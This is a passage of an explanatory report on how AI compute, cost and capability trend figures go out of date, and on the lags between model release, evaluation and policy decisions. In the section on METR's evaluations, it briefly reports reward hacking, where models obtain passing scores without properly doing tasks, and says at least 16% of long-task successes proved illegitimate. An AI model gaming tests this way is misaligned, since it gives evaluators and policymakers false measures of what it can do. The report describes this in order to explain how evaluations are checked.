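# Keeping AI compute, cost and capability trend estimates current for governance decisions

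## What the estimates are and which decisions rest on them

AI trend estimates are published figures for how fast three things are growing: the computation used to train models, the cost of that computation, and the difficulty of the tasks those models can do. A few research organisations produce most of these figures. Lawmakers, export-control offices and government safety institutes rely on them to decide which companies a rule should cover, which chips may be exported, and how soon to prepare for a new capability. Some of these quantities grow fivefold in a year, so a figure that was correct when officials drafted a rule may be badly wrong by the time the rule applies.

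Compute gets so much attention because governments can regulate it. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) points out that data, algorithms and trained models are easy to share, whereas computing hardware is physical, countable and comes from a very concentrated supply chain. The paper also lists weaknesses of governing through compute. Better algorithms let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations, and some narrow models may be dangerous even at a small scale. Officials therefore need figures for what models can do as well as for what went into them.

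### The quantities

A FLOP (floating-point operation) is a single addition or multiplication of the kind of number that computers use for fractions and very large values. FLOP per second measures a chip's speed, and writers often confuse it with FLOP, which measures an amount of work. Nvidia's H100, the field's usual reference chip, performs about 10^15 FLOP per second at the precision common in training.

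Training compute is the total number of floating-point operations (FLOP) used to train a model. It excludes the operations the model performs later, when people use it. Training compute for frontier language models, the most advanced at any given date, has grown 5× a year since 2020, according to *Trends in AI*, a dashboard that the research organisation Epoch AI last updated on 5 November 2026. Among the top five models, that is roughly a ten-thousandfold increase.

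Installed computing capacity is the hardware available at a given time, however its owner uses it. Analysts count it in H100-equivalents, the number of H100 chips that would provide the same computing power. The largest known AI data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 1.5 million by Epoch AI's estimate. Chip sales are a separate measure because they add to installed capacity. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5× a year.

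Training cost is the money a developer spends on a training run, mostly for chips (bought or rented) and electricity; some estimates add the researchers' pay. Epoch AI estimates that it grows 3.5× a year. Cost rises more slowly than compute because a dollar buys more computation each year. Dividing the 5× yearly growth in compute by 3.5 implies that computation per dollar grows about 1.43× a year. Epoch AI estimates separately that AI chip performance per dollar grows 1.49× a year. The two figures are close but not strictly comparable, because the chip figure starts in 2023 and the compute figure in 2020.

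Price per token is what a developer charges customers to use a finished model. A token is a fragment of text, usually a little shorter than a word. Price lists give one rate per million tokens the customer sends and another per million the model produces. Meta's Muse Ember, a model for repetitive tasks, costs $0.10 per million input tokens, as PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reported in November 2026. Bills can be very large even when the price per token is low. In October, the median researcher at OpenAI used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026).

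A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule, so anyone can use it to compare models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 in July 2026 (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). That score is close to the benchmark's ceiling, the point at which scores no longer distinguish stronger models from one another.

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, proposed the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* because it is hard to say what a benchmark percentage means outside the benchmark. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. The name misleads people, so METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon describes the difficulty of the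 task by the time a human needs, not how long the model works alone. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the writer Naam reads METR's chart as showing that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 4 hours at the stricter level of 80% success in early 2026.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) gives each model a single score, which Epoch AI computes from many benchmarks of differing difficulty. Epoch AI set the scale arbitrarily, with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, so only differences between scores are meaningful. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024.

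### Levels, trends and doubling times

The figures so far are either level estimates or trend estimates, and errors in the two have different effects. A level estimate gives the size of a quantity at one date, such as 1.5 million H100-equivalents at Colossus 2. A trend estimate gives a quantity's rate of change, such as 5× a year for training compute. Planning usually requires both, because a projection starts from a level and applies a trend to it. If the level is too low by half, the whole projection is too low by half. An error in the trend compounds, so assuming 4× a year when the true rate is 5× makes the projection too low by a factor of 1.25 after one year and nearly 2 after three.

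Publishers state the same trend in several forms, most often as a growth factor per year or a doubling time, the time in which an exponentially growing quantity doubles. To get from one to the other, call the yearly growth factor g and the doubling time in months T. After T months the quantity has grown by g^(T/12), and that has to equal 2. Solving for T gives

T = 12 × ln 2 / ln g

where ln is the natural logarithm. For training compute g is 5, so T = 12 × 0.693 / 1.609, or about 5.2 months. In the other direction, g = 2^(12/T). A doubling time of four months therefore means 8× a year, and one of three months means 16×. Doubling times look deceptively close together: the month between three and four is the difference between growing eightfold and growing sixteenfold.

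Some charts show growth in orders of magnitude (factors of ten) per year, a number equal to the base-10 logarithm of g. The growth factors below come from Epoch AI, and the other columns follow from the formulas.

| Quantity | Growth per year | Doubling time | Orders of magnitude per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5× | 5.2 months | 0.70 |
| Training cost | 3.5× | 6.6 months | 0.54 |
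| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 2.5× | 9.1 months | 0.40 |
| AI chip performance per dollar | 1.49× | 20.9 months | 0.17 |

The ECI does not belong in this table because it rises linearly and so has no doubling time. A rough conversion is still possible, because when Epoch AI launched the index, a gain of 5 points appeared to correspond to about one doubling of METR's time horizon. At that rate, 14 points a year would be 2.8 doublings, or one every 4.3 months. This is close to the four months given for METR's plot in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. The two measures cover much of the same subject matter, especially software tasks, so their agreement is weaker support than agreement between unrelated measures would be.

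### Who produces the figures

Epoch AI's estimates have the broadest range: training compute, cost, chips, data centres and the ECI. Much of its data comes from the companies whose progress it tracks. It takes some of the benchmark scores for the ECI from developers' own reports, and it acknowledges that developers may select favourable ones. To counter this, it also runs tests itself and collects results from independent leaderboards, which publish scores whether or not they are favourable.

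METR produces the time horizon estimates. On 20 November 2026 it published new results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), using much longer and more open-ended tasks than its older set. In a newer line of work, METR staff examine a developer from the inside. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) evaluates how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own research. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders have to take a large part of the reasoning on trust.

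The UK AI Security Institute is a government body that tests advanced models, sometimes before their release, for abilities that bear on national security, such as breaking into computer systems. Stanford University's AI Index is a yearly report that compiles other people's measurements, including Epoch AI's. Busy readers in ministries find it convenient, but some of its figures inevitably date from before the year on the cover.

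Developers know facts that everyone else has to estimate. They routinely publish prices and benchmark scores, and some have begun to release measurements of their own work. OpenAI estimates that in October 2026 its coding agents (AI systems that carry out programming work in many steps) independently completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Outsiders could not have produced that estimate and cannot easily check it.

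### The decisions

One kind of decision concerns who falls under a law. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP, and places extra duties on its provider. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The laws differ in whether and how these compute thresholds can be changed. A regulator needs a level estimate to tell whether a particular model exceeds the threshold, and a trend estimate to predict how many more will.

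If frontier training compute keeps growing 5× a year, it will cross the tenfold gap between the two thresholds in about 17 months. A developer whose largest training run used 2 × 10^25 FLOP would reach the Californian threshold in one year if it kept pace with that trend. Colossus 2, with the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s, would perform 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP per second at the H100's rated speed and reach the lower threshold of 10^25 FLOP in less than two hours. Real training runs get perhaps a third to a half of the rated speed, so it would take about four to six hours.

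Export controls on chips depend on hardware figures. Officials set a technical threshold, require a licence for chips above it, and hope that it separates what a rival would need for frontier training from ordinary commerce. To set it, they need to know how fast chips are, how much computing power a given sum buys, and how much capacity the rival already has, all of which change. A fixed threshold catches a growing share of ordinary products as chips get faster, and a buyer limited to weaker chips can buy more of them as prices fall. The average yearly gain is a poor guide to when this will happen, because progress is uneven. Epoch AI finds that performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell generation came to dominate spending. Sastry and colleagues recommend that governments periodically revisit which computing technologies they control.

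If models will soon be able to find serious software flaws unaided, or do much of the work of AI research, safety institutes and ministries need to hire specialists, build tests and draft rules beforehand. Suppose this preparation takes a year, and models' time horizon (the length of the tasks they can handle) doubles every four months. The models available at the end of the year will then handle tasks eight times as long as the models available at the start could.

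The reliability of that projection is disputed. Naam argues that it is badly misleading about real work. Using the companies' internal data, he estimates that the length of research task AI completes with 80% success is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes his own correction for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from the ECI are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. METR would accept part of this criticism, since it describes its tasks as much "cleaner" than real work and times people who are new to a project, who need longer than the project's own experts. Naam replies that such differences might account for a factor of ten, well short of the gap he finds. METR's November results also give him some support, since its staff judged none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. A planner has reason to consider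 both sets of numbers, because METR gives many developers' models the same test, while the internal data cover the work the planner is worried about but come from two companies that grade their own results.

### An example: ARC-AGI-3

In March 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that puts a model in small turn-based games without telling it the rules or the goal. People could solve every game, but frontier models scored below 1% (Chollet 2026). The best launch score was 0.37% (The Decoder, *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans*), though an April revision of Chollet's paper gave the top score as 0.5%. ARC Prize recorded 30.16% for Claude Opus 5 on 24 July. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on 3 September (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*).

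That last figure comes from ARC Prize's Standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, which gives every company's model the same minimal interface. Astra scored 99.9% on the same day with a harness that used OpenAI's own memory features, but comparing that score with the March scores would mix the effect of changing the model with the effect of changing the harness. Scores from the Standard harness may not be fully comparable over time either, because ARC Prize vouches that it treats providers evenly, not that the set-up stayed the same between March and September. The scoring rule also squares the penalty for wasted moves, so a model that takes 100 actions where a person takes 10 earns 1% for the level. A model can therefore score near zero even if it completes some levels inefficiently.

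None of that comes close to explaining a rise from 0.5% to 62.7% in under six months. A September briefing that cited the March result as evidence of what AI cannot do would have been wrong, even though the figure was genuine and came from a reputable source. The September score is also becoming outdated. OpenAI had released Astra 6.2 by 26 November, when Zvi reviewed the month's releases in *AI #196*.

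## What makes a trend figure out of date

By September 2026, the March score on ARC-AGI-3 was out of date as a measure of what AI could do. A figure is out of date when it no longer supports the present-tense claim someone makes with it, whatever its age. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP to train, and that statement won't go out of date. But the claim "The largest training run uses 5 × 10^26 FLOP" relies on the same number and will be out of date as soon as somebody finishes a larger run.

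Whether a figure is out of date also depends on how precise the claim has to be. An official can still rely on the 2023 estimate of GPT-4's training compute, 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, to tell whether any model has passed the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, but needs newer data to tell how many have.

### Old, wrong, revised or irrelevant

Old figures are often still accurate enough to use. In 2022 Epoch AI found that the compute used to train notable models had grown about 4× a year since 2010, and a later Epoch AI report recommended 4–5× as the summary figure. The current estimate for frontier language models is 5× a year, with a 90% confidence interval of 4× to 6×, according to Epoch AI's summary of its main findings, so someone who still quotes "4–5× a year" is barely misled.

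A wrong figure was inaccurate even on its data date (the date of the newest observation behind it), so waiting for new data won't uncover the mistake. Readers can find it hard to tell a wrong figure from an out-of-date one. Epoch AI's page on training compute since 2010 gives 4.4× a year in its headline and 4.7× in the results table below. One of these figures may be left over from another version of the data, or may be a slip. The difference matters little here because the confidence interval, 4.3× to 5.2×, includes both.

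A trend figure can go out of date when its source revises past values. Globaia, which charts the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) on a public dashboard, warns that Epoch AI refits the whole index as it adds models and benchmarks, so earlier scores can shift by a few points. An analyst who subtracts a score copied in January from one copied in November may mistake part of the refit's effect for progress. Taking both scores from the same version of the index avoids this error.

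A figure can also be accurate and recent but measure something other than what the reader needs. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) charts the peak speed of chips when they calculate with 32-bit numbers. Modern AI training typically uses shorter, less precise numbers, which chips process faster, so even an up-to-date 32-bit series does not measure what a dollar buys for AI training.

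### Four ways to go stale

A trend figure goes out of date most simply when the quantity it measures changes. Epoch AI's summary of its findings lists Anthropic and Amazon's New Carlisle site as the largest known AI data centre, at roughly 700,000 H100-equivalents, but Epoch AI's trends page lists Colossus 2, at 1.5 million. The summary links to survey data from July 2026, so it was edited that month or later, yet its data-centre figure is too low by a factor of 2.1. The newer figure will also go out of date, as Epoch AI expects Meta's Hyperion site to reach 3.7 million by January 2028.

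A change in the growth rate does more damage, because people use rates to forecast. An out-of-date rate can overstate progress as well as understate it. The computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew roughly 6× a year during 2023, when Nvidia's H100 led a surge in supply, and has grown about 2.5× a year since 2024. A planner who assumed at the start of 2024 that the 2023 rate would last would have predicted 36-fold growth over two years. Actual growth was about sixfold, so the forecast would have been nearly six times too high.

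Sometimes a trend figure goes out of date because the benchmark or index behind it can no longer track progress, and newer scores don't help. This happens when models approach the maximum score on a benchmark such as ARC-AGI-1. It can also happen when an index is revised. Until November 2026, Globaia's dashboard used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, another composite score for AI models. Version 5 of that index gave good scores for the newest models but did not re-score older ones, so it could no longer show progress since 2023, and Globaia switched to the ECI.

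Finally, the thing measured can be redefined while its name stays the same. "Chip performance", for example, can refer to calculations with 16-bit, 32-bit or 64-bit numbers, which have improved at different rates. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) covers Nvidia's data-centre chips from the mid-2000s to 2025 and finds that performance doubled every 1.43 years with 16-bit numbers and every 1.67 years with 32-bit numbers. With 64-bit numbers, which many scientific simulations need, the doubling time was between 2.05 and 3.79 years. Over three years, performance would grow more than fourfold at the 16-bit rate but only 1.7-fold at the slowest 64-bit rate.

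Performance-per-dollar figures also depend on which chips are counted and whose price is used. Epoch AI multiplies each chip's operations per second by the number of bits it handles, so a chip doesn't look twice as fast merely because it works on numbers half as long. It then averages over all the chips sold in a quarter, weighted by spending. At the end of 2025 the average was about 1.4 × 10^12 bit-operations per second per dollar, while the best chip, Google's TPU v6e, offered 3.6 × 10^12. Part of that gap arises because Epoch AI prices the Google chip at what Google pays its manufacturing partners and the Nvidia chips at what customers pay Nvidia. A reader who compares "the best available" in one year's report with "the average purchase" in the next could mistakenly conclude that chips had become worse value.

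Changing a trend's start date also redefines the figure, but readers are less likely to notice. In December 2025, Epoch AI's *Machine Learning Trends* (2025) reported that the ECI had risen 15.5 points a year since the start of 2024, with a 90% interval of 13 to 18. The current figure is 14 points a year since September 2024. The drop is poor evidence of a slowdown, because the new rate is within the old interval and covers a different period.

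### How much error a lag causes

For a quantity that grows exponentially, the cost of using an old level is easy to work out. Call the doubling time D and the lag L, where the lag is the time between the data date and the moment someone uses the figure. During the lag the quantity doubles L/D times. The true level is therefore 2^(L/D) times the published one, and the published level is too low by a factor of

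2^(L/D)

To keep the error below some factor k, we need 2^(L/D) ≤ k. Taking base-2 logarithms of both sides gives the longest acceptable lag:

L ≤ D × log2(k)

Training compute doubles every 5.2 months, so a 12-month-old estimate of its level is too low by a factor of about 5 (2^(12/5.2)). Chip performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, so an estimate of the same age is too low by a factor of only about 1.5 (2^(1/1.7)). The table shows the same calculation for the other growth rates that Epoch AI publishes.

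| Quantity | Doubling time | Error after a 12-month lag | Longest lag for an error below 1.5× | Longest lag for an error below 2× |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute, frontier language models | 5.2 months | 5× | 3.0 months | 5.2 months |
| Training cost | 6.6 months | 3.5× | 3.9 months | 6.6 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold per quarter | 9.1 months | 2.5× | 5.3 months | 9.1 months |
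| AI chip performance per dollar | 20.9 months | 1.5× | 12.2 months | 20.9 months |

A yearly report can just about keep up with chip performance per dollar. It can't keep up with training compute: even if its level was current on the day it came out, it is too low by a factor of five on the eve of the next edition. (The ECI rises in a straight line, so there the error adds instead of multiplying, at about 14 points for a year's lag.)

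The formula assumes steady growth, but real growth is uneven. Chip performance per dollar grew by only about 6% a year until mid-2024 and then roughly doubled each year. A year-old figure was therefore off by about 1.06× in the slow period and about 2× in the fast one, while the formula gave 1.5× for both.

Still, anyone who knows the data date can repair a stale level by multiplying it by 2^(L/D). A wrong rate is harder to deal with, because its error compounds. Suppose a ministry assumes that the length of task AI can complete doubles every seven months when it really doubles every four. After a year the ministry expects growth of 2^(12/7), or 3.3×, and gets 2^(12/4), or 8×. After two years it expects 10.8× and gets 64×. In general, with D_true for the real doubling time and D_assumed for the ministry's, the projection after t months is too low by

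2^(t/D_true − t/D_assumed)

With these numbers, the shortfall doubles about every nine months. Correcting the starting level doesn't help much, because the ministry would still be using the same wrong rate.

### Three dates on one figure

Calculating a figure's lag requires the data date, but readers usually see a different date. The publication date is when the figure was first released. The page date is the date on the web page or report that prints the figure, and it may change with any edit, even if the figure stays the same.

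An earlier version of the chip chart, Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2024), shows that a chart's data can be older than its update date suggests. It covered chips from 2008 to 2023 and was last updated on 11 July 2024. It was still online on 3 September 2025, with the next update due that October. A reader that September might have thought the figure was a little over a year old, but its newest data was at least 20 months old. By Epoch AI's newer measure, chips bought in 2025 delivered about 2.3 times as much performance per dollar as those bought in 2023. This is only a rough guide to what the reader missed, because the two series define performance differently.

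A growth rate describes the whole period it was estimated from. If analysts fit a line to data spread evenly from the start of 2020 to mid-2025, the midpoint of that data is late 2022. Adding one recent model hardly moves the line, so the estimated rate is stable but slow to reflect a change in the trend.

### How recent is the 5×-a-year figure?

Epoch AI's trends page, dated 5 November 2026, doesn't list the models behind its training compute estimate, so readers need another source to find out how old those models are.

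The best evidence is the list of models on Epoch AI's page about training compute since 2010. The newest entry is Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, from 5 September 2025, but at 1.5 × 10^25 FLOP it is too small to count as a frontier model. In a related analysis, Epoch AI defines a frontier model as one of the five largest by compute when it came out, and by September 2025 the fifth-largest on the list was Gemini 1.0 Ultra at 5 × 10^25 FLOP. The newest frontier model on the list is Grok 4, from 9 July 2025. The list doesn't include GPT-5, which OpenAI released that August, and Epoch AI excludes models for which it has no compute estimate.

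Two other clues point to roughly the same period. Epoch AI's summary, the one edited in or after July 2026, still describes Grok 4 as the largest known training run. The trends page puts total growth since 2020 at about 10,000×, which at 5× a year takes log(10,000)/log(5), or 5.7 years. Counting from the start of 2020, that gives about September 2025. I would not rely on this calculation, because 10,000 is a round number and a slightly different starting point or rate would shift the date by months.

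However, *Frontier training compute*, by Poleg, charts the largest runs from Epoch AI's database and gives August 2026 as the latest observation. The database may therefore include newer models than the list does, and Epoch AI may have used them in its fit. The newest data behind the 5× figure could be about three to 16 months older than the date on the page.

The rate itself is fairly robust to this. Epoch AI gets about 4.2× a year when it starts from 2018, and its *Compute scaling may slow once training durations reach their limits* gives 4.8× for frontier models. These fits share many models, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, but they give no reason to think "5× a year since 2020" is badly off. However, a fit that may contain no frontier model from the past year can't show whether compute grew 5× in that year.

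The estimate of the level is much less reliable. If the largest training runs kept pace with the trend for the 16 months after Grok 4, they grew 8.4-fold and now use about 4 × 10^27 FLOP. Outsiders can't easily tell whether that happened, because an unchanged record could mean that the largest runs stopped growing or that developers stopped disclosing them.

Other figures on the same page have different data dates. The series for chip performance per dollar ends in the fourth quarter of 2025 because Epoch AI's sales estimates for later quarters are incomplete. Its latest data were about ten months old when Epoch AI updated the page.

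### When studies of AI models go stale

The same problem affects studies of what individual models can do. In *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence*, Iacono (2026) audited 40 such studies published between 18 July 2025 and 17 July 2026 (25 journal articles, 14 preprints and one laboratory report). The newest model each study tested had been released a median of 281 days before the study appeared, with a range of 11 to 939 days. The median was 395 days for journal articles and 56 for preprints, although three preprints posted on a single day in July 2026 used models between 455 and 722 days old.

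In 35 of the 40 studies, the developer had already released a successor to at least one of the model families tested. Only three studies clearly reran any of their tests on a successor, and only seven identified the exact version of a model they had used.

Iacono separates this count, which he calls model age, from claim currency, the extent to which a conclusion still holds after models and the systems around them have changed. He expects some kinds of claim to age much faster than others:

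| Kind of claim | Likely sensitivity to new models |
|---|---|
| Current capability or ranking | High after a major successor or a change in how the test runs |
| Behaviour of a deployed product, such as refusals, speed and cost | High when the product or its policies change |
| Patterns of error | Variable, since a pattern may persist after the score changes |
| Effects on people and institutions | Often slower, though still dependent on the model |

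Two of his cases show why age alone is a poor test. A 500-day-old study may still be authoritative about a past intervention. A close match in his corpus is a study by Bai and colleagues of GPTutor, a tutoring system built on a precisely identified version of GPT-4o mini. That version was about 519 days old when the study was published, but the study remains evidence about how those students responded to that tutor, however many models have come out since.

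Even a 20-day-old benchmark result may mislead if the report leaves out the test set-up or draws conclusions about "AI" in general, or if the product passes some requests to a different model. Anthropic has reported that requests to Claude Fable 5 that trigger its safeguards can go to the older Opus 4.8. A test with many such requests could partly measure Opus 4.8, even though the results are published as Fable 5's.

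Under Iacono's proposal, authors state what kind of claim they are making and record exactly which model they tested, when and with what settings. When a journal accepts the paper, they add a note on models released since the test. If an important conclusion is likely to have changed, they retest a small set of cases chosen in advance and publish the result as a dated update, leaving the original intact. They also name the event or date that will trigger the next review, and report each score with the model version and test date. Dated wording is clumsier but much harder to misuse. Epoch AI's compute figure, for example, would become something like "5× a year from 2020 to at least July 2025".

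The audit can't show how common the problem is, because Iacono chose the 40 studies for variety, developed the search as he went, and had no second person check his coding. He used GPT-5.6 Sol Pro to help find studies and draft the paper over two days. Counting from the newest model can also make a study look more current than it is. For example, Kliem and colleagues tested ChatGPT-3.5 in 2023–24 and added GPT-5 late, so their paper counts as 21 days old. Iacono doesn't estimate a half-life, despite the paper's title, and nobody has yet tested whether the framework improves decisions.

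*Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers that evaluate language models. In the 12,668 that could be scored, the median paper's models trailed the best available model by 10.45 ECI points at the time of testing, excluding any publication delay. At the current pace of 14 points a year, that is about nine months of progress. The size of the gap is uncertain because most papers don't say when testing took place, so Gringras and Salahshoor had to estimate the date. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was only 3.52 points. Those may be the more careful papers, or the estimated dates may inflate the gap for the others. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text stated an evaluation date, so readers can't work out the lag for the rest.

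## Where the time goes between a new model and a policy decision

Evidence about a new AI model typically reaches a policymaker in five stages. The developer finishes the model and later releases it. Someone evaluates it, then publishes the result. Experts include that result in an official synthesis, an overview of the evidence for governments, and an official uses the synthesis to make a decision. Stages can overlap, and governments sometimes skip the synthesis. The delays range from zero to more than a year.

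### From a finished model to its release

Outsiders date a model from its release, but the developer may have had it for months. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, Anthropic finished training three models between July and October 2026, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, and had released none of them by 5 November, when METR published its assessment of research at the company. Model 2, finished in July, had therefore gone more than three months without a release. The eventual delay will be longer, and some models are never released. The assessment also covers a model from 2022 that Anthropic has kept to itself.

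Leaving out internal models can bias a growth rate as well as a level. Anthropic estimated in its Haiku 5.5 technical report that its models' scores on its own version of the ECI were rising 1.7 times as fast as before. METR's estimate was 1.9 times, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to the unreleased models that METR included. Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone fit a single jump at Claude Mythos with an otherwise steady pace, and that the internal models rule this out. The numbers are less decisive than that, because METR's 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 includes Anthropic's estimate, and METR warns that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate any acceleration since.

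Government testing can also delay a release. OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners on 26 June 2026 and launched it publicly 13 days later, on 9 July. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the US government had asked for the limited preview as a way to assess the model's capabilities. A delay like this shortens the lag for the government that requested it, while every other government has to wait longer.

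### From release to evaluation

A time horizon evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. Staff first connect the model to a scaffold, the software that gives it tools, and adjust the set-up on a small group of practice tasks. Then they run the model six times on each task in the main set, about 1,000 runs in all. In theory the runs take about a day, but staff have to restart some when the software breaks or a task needs fixing. Afterwards they look for reward hacking, where a model gets a passing score without properly doing the task. Software flags suspicious runs, and several people review them.

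Reviewing the runs is worth the time because, on tasks longer than eight hours, at least 16% of those first counted as successes turned out to be illegitimate, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*.

METR doesn't promise to test every important model, because its capacity is limited. By mid-August 2026 it still had no time horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5. The wait for results varies among the models it did test. The table compares some of the dates in METR's update log with the developers' release dates.

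| Model | Release | Entry in METR's log | Wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 16 April 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 July 2025 | 11 days |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 6 August 2025 | None |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 3 February 2026 | 77 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 24 November 2025 | 19 December 2025 | 25 days |
| GPT-5.2 | 11 December 2025 | 4 February 2026 | 55 days |
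| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February 2026 | 20 February 2026 | 15 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 7 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 | 31 days |

The wait disappears when a developer gives METR access before the launch. The two longest waits in the table ended within a day of each other, shortly after METR switched to a larger set of tasks. The switch probably caused part of the delay.

Quick results can need correcting. METR first gave Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 14.5 hours, then corrected a mistake in its calculations on 3 March, 11 days after listing it. The current value is about 12.0 hours, so the first was 21% too high. But figures also go out of date while officials wait for firmer ones. Metavert gives METR's doubling time since 2023 as about 129 days, and at that rate the best time horizon grows by 21% in about five weeks. An official who waited longer than that would have had a firmer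 figure that was further from the current level than the uncorrected one had been.

METR's entry for Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May was its last for months. As of October, according to Metavert, every newer frontier model was missing. Dashboards that draw on METR's data had the same gap. In *The Task Horizon*, Poleg expects a new observation every month, but the latest on his chart is from April. METR released an updated plot on 20 November, 196 days after the May entry. Between those dates, developers released Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5.

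METR kept testing models during those months and reported on GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5, but its task set could no longer measure time horizons reliably for the strongest models. When it added Claude Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The updated plot needed tasks that would take people far longer, so this delay came more from building a new test than from running one.

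### From evaluation to publication

A specialist evaluator can publish a summary on the day a model is released. METR (2026) did this for Claude Opus 5.5, after having access to the model over 10 business days before the launch and trying it on five tasks. METR wanted to know whether the model would dramatically speed up Anthropic's research, so the summary doesn't replace the missing time horizon. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR signed it off.

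Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that four METR researchers spent 11 weeks on the larger assessment of Anthropic. They finished on 29 October and published a week later. Without Anthropic's redactions, the assessment might have taken much longer to agree on or never have appeared. Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish said the redacted evidence was proprietary and could help competitors speed up their own research.

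Developers who report on themselves can be nearly as quick. In September, OpenAI published its success rates for January to July, and its November update covers the period up to October.

Academic research is slower, and much of it starts with an old model. Gringras and Salahshoor, who first posted their audit in May 2026, searched OpenAlex, an open catalogue of research, for papers on language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 records. They used a DeepSeek language model to screen the titles and abstracts, keeping papers that tested a named model on a task in an applied field such as medicine, law or coding. For the ECI comparison, they used the strongest model in each paper.

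The models tested were a median of 10.45 points behind the best available model (3.52 in the few papers that dated their tests), and this gap grew by about 4 points a year. Part of it comes from researchers testing a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Settings can widen the real gap further without changing the ECI comparison. For example, some models can reason at length before answering, but only 21.2% of the full-text papers on such models said whether the researchers had switched this on.

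Publication delay adds to this gap. Even a journal that published every paper the day it arrived would print evidence about models well behind the frontier. The audit may understate the gap, because it probably missed about 40% of the relevant papers in the sampled categories, and those papers seemed to use somewhat weaker models.

Bin Tareaf, Al-Rajab and Loucif (2026), in *The widening evaluation gap in medical large language model research*, measure a different interval, from the release of the newest model a study names to the study's publication. They collected 11,628 records from January 2023 to June 2026 from PubMed, the main index of medical research, and could calculate the interval for 5,775 of them. The average rose from about four months at the start of 2023 to 18 months by the second quarter of 2026. It would have reached almost 33 months if researchers had kept using the same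 mix of model families as in 2023. Their move to newer models offset only 56% of the ageing.

Randomised trials, which assign participants to conditions by chance, were the most rigorous studies but used some of the oldest models. The median trial was published 21 months after its model came out, compared with three months for the median preprint, a paper posted without peer review. Only half of the trials that named a model gave enough detail to identify the version, so readers can't always tell which system the results apply to.

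Bin Tareaf and colleagues attribute this difference to the choice of model, not the length of trials. They found that 62% of randomised trials tested a model family that its developer had stopped updating, compared with 16% of preprints. Among studies of families still in development, randomised trials were no further behind than other designs. If they are right, researchers could make trials much more current without shortening them, either by planning to use the newest model available when they register the trial or by designing the trial so that they can replace the model partway through.

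But the data don't establish this. A team that started a trial with ChatGPT in early 2023 chose a model that was current then but became obsolete during the trial, so the length of the trial may partly explain what looks like a poor choice. The method also seems to assume that a study used a recent version of whichever model family it names. A trial that tested the original GPT-4 and appeared two years later could then count as nearly up to date. When the researchers assumed instead that every study had used the earliest version, the lag grew about twice as fast. The comparison for current families also includes only 22 randomised trials.

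Neither study shows how many published conclusions are now wrong, because neither repeated old tests with newer models. As Gringras and Salahshoor note, a finding based on models behind the frontier is not necessarily false. The studies also don't isolate the time between test and publication. The first covers only the time up to the test, and the second measures the whole period between a model's release and the paper.

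The figures for medical studies also exclude papers that don't name a model in the title or abstract, which are about a third of the randomised trials and nearly two-thirds of the preprints. The three-month median therefore describes a minority of preprints, and these may be better reported than the rest.

### From publication to official synthesis

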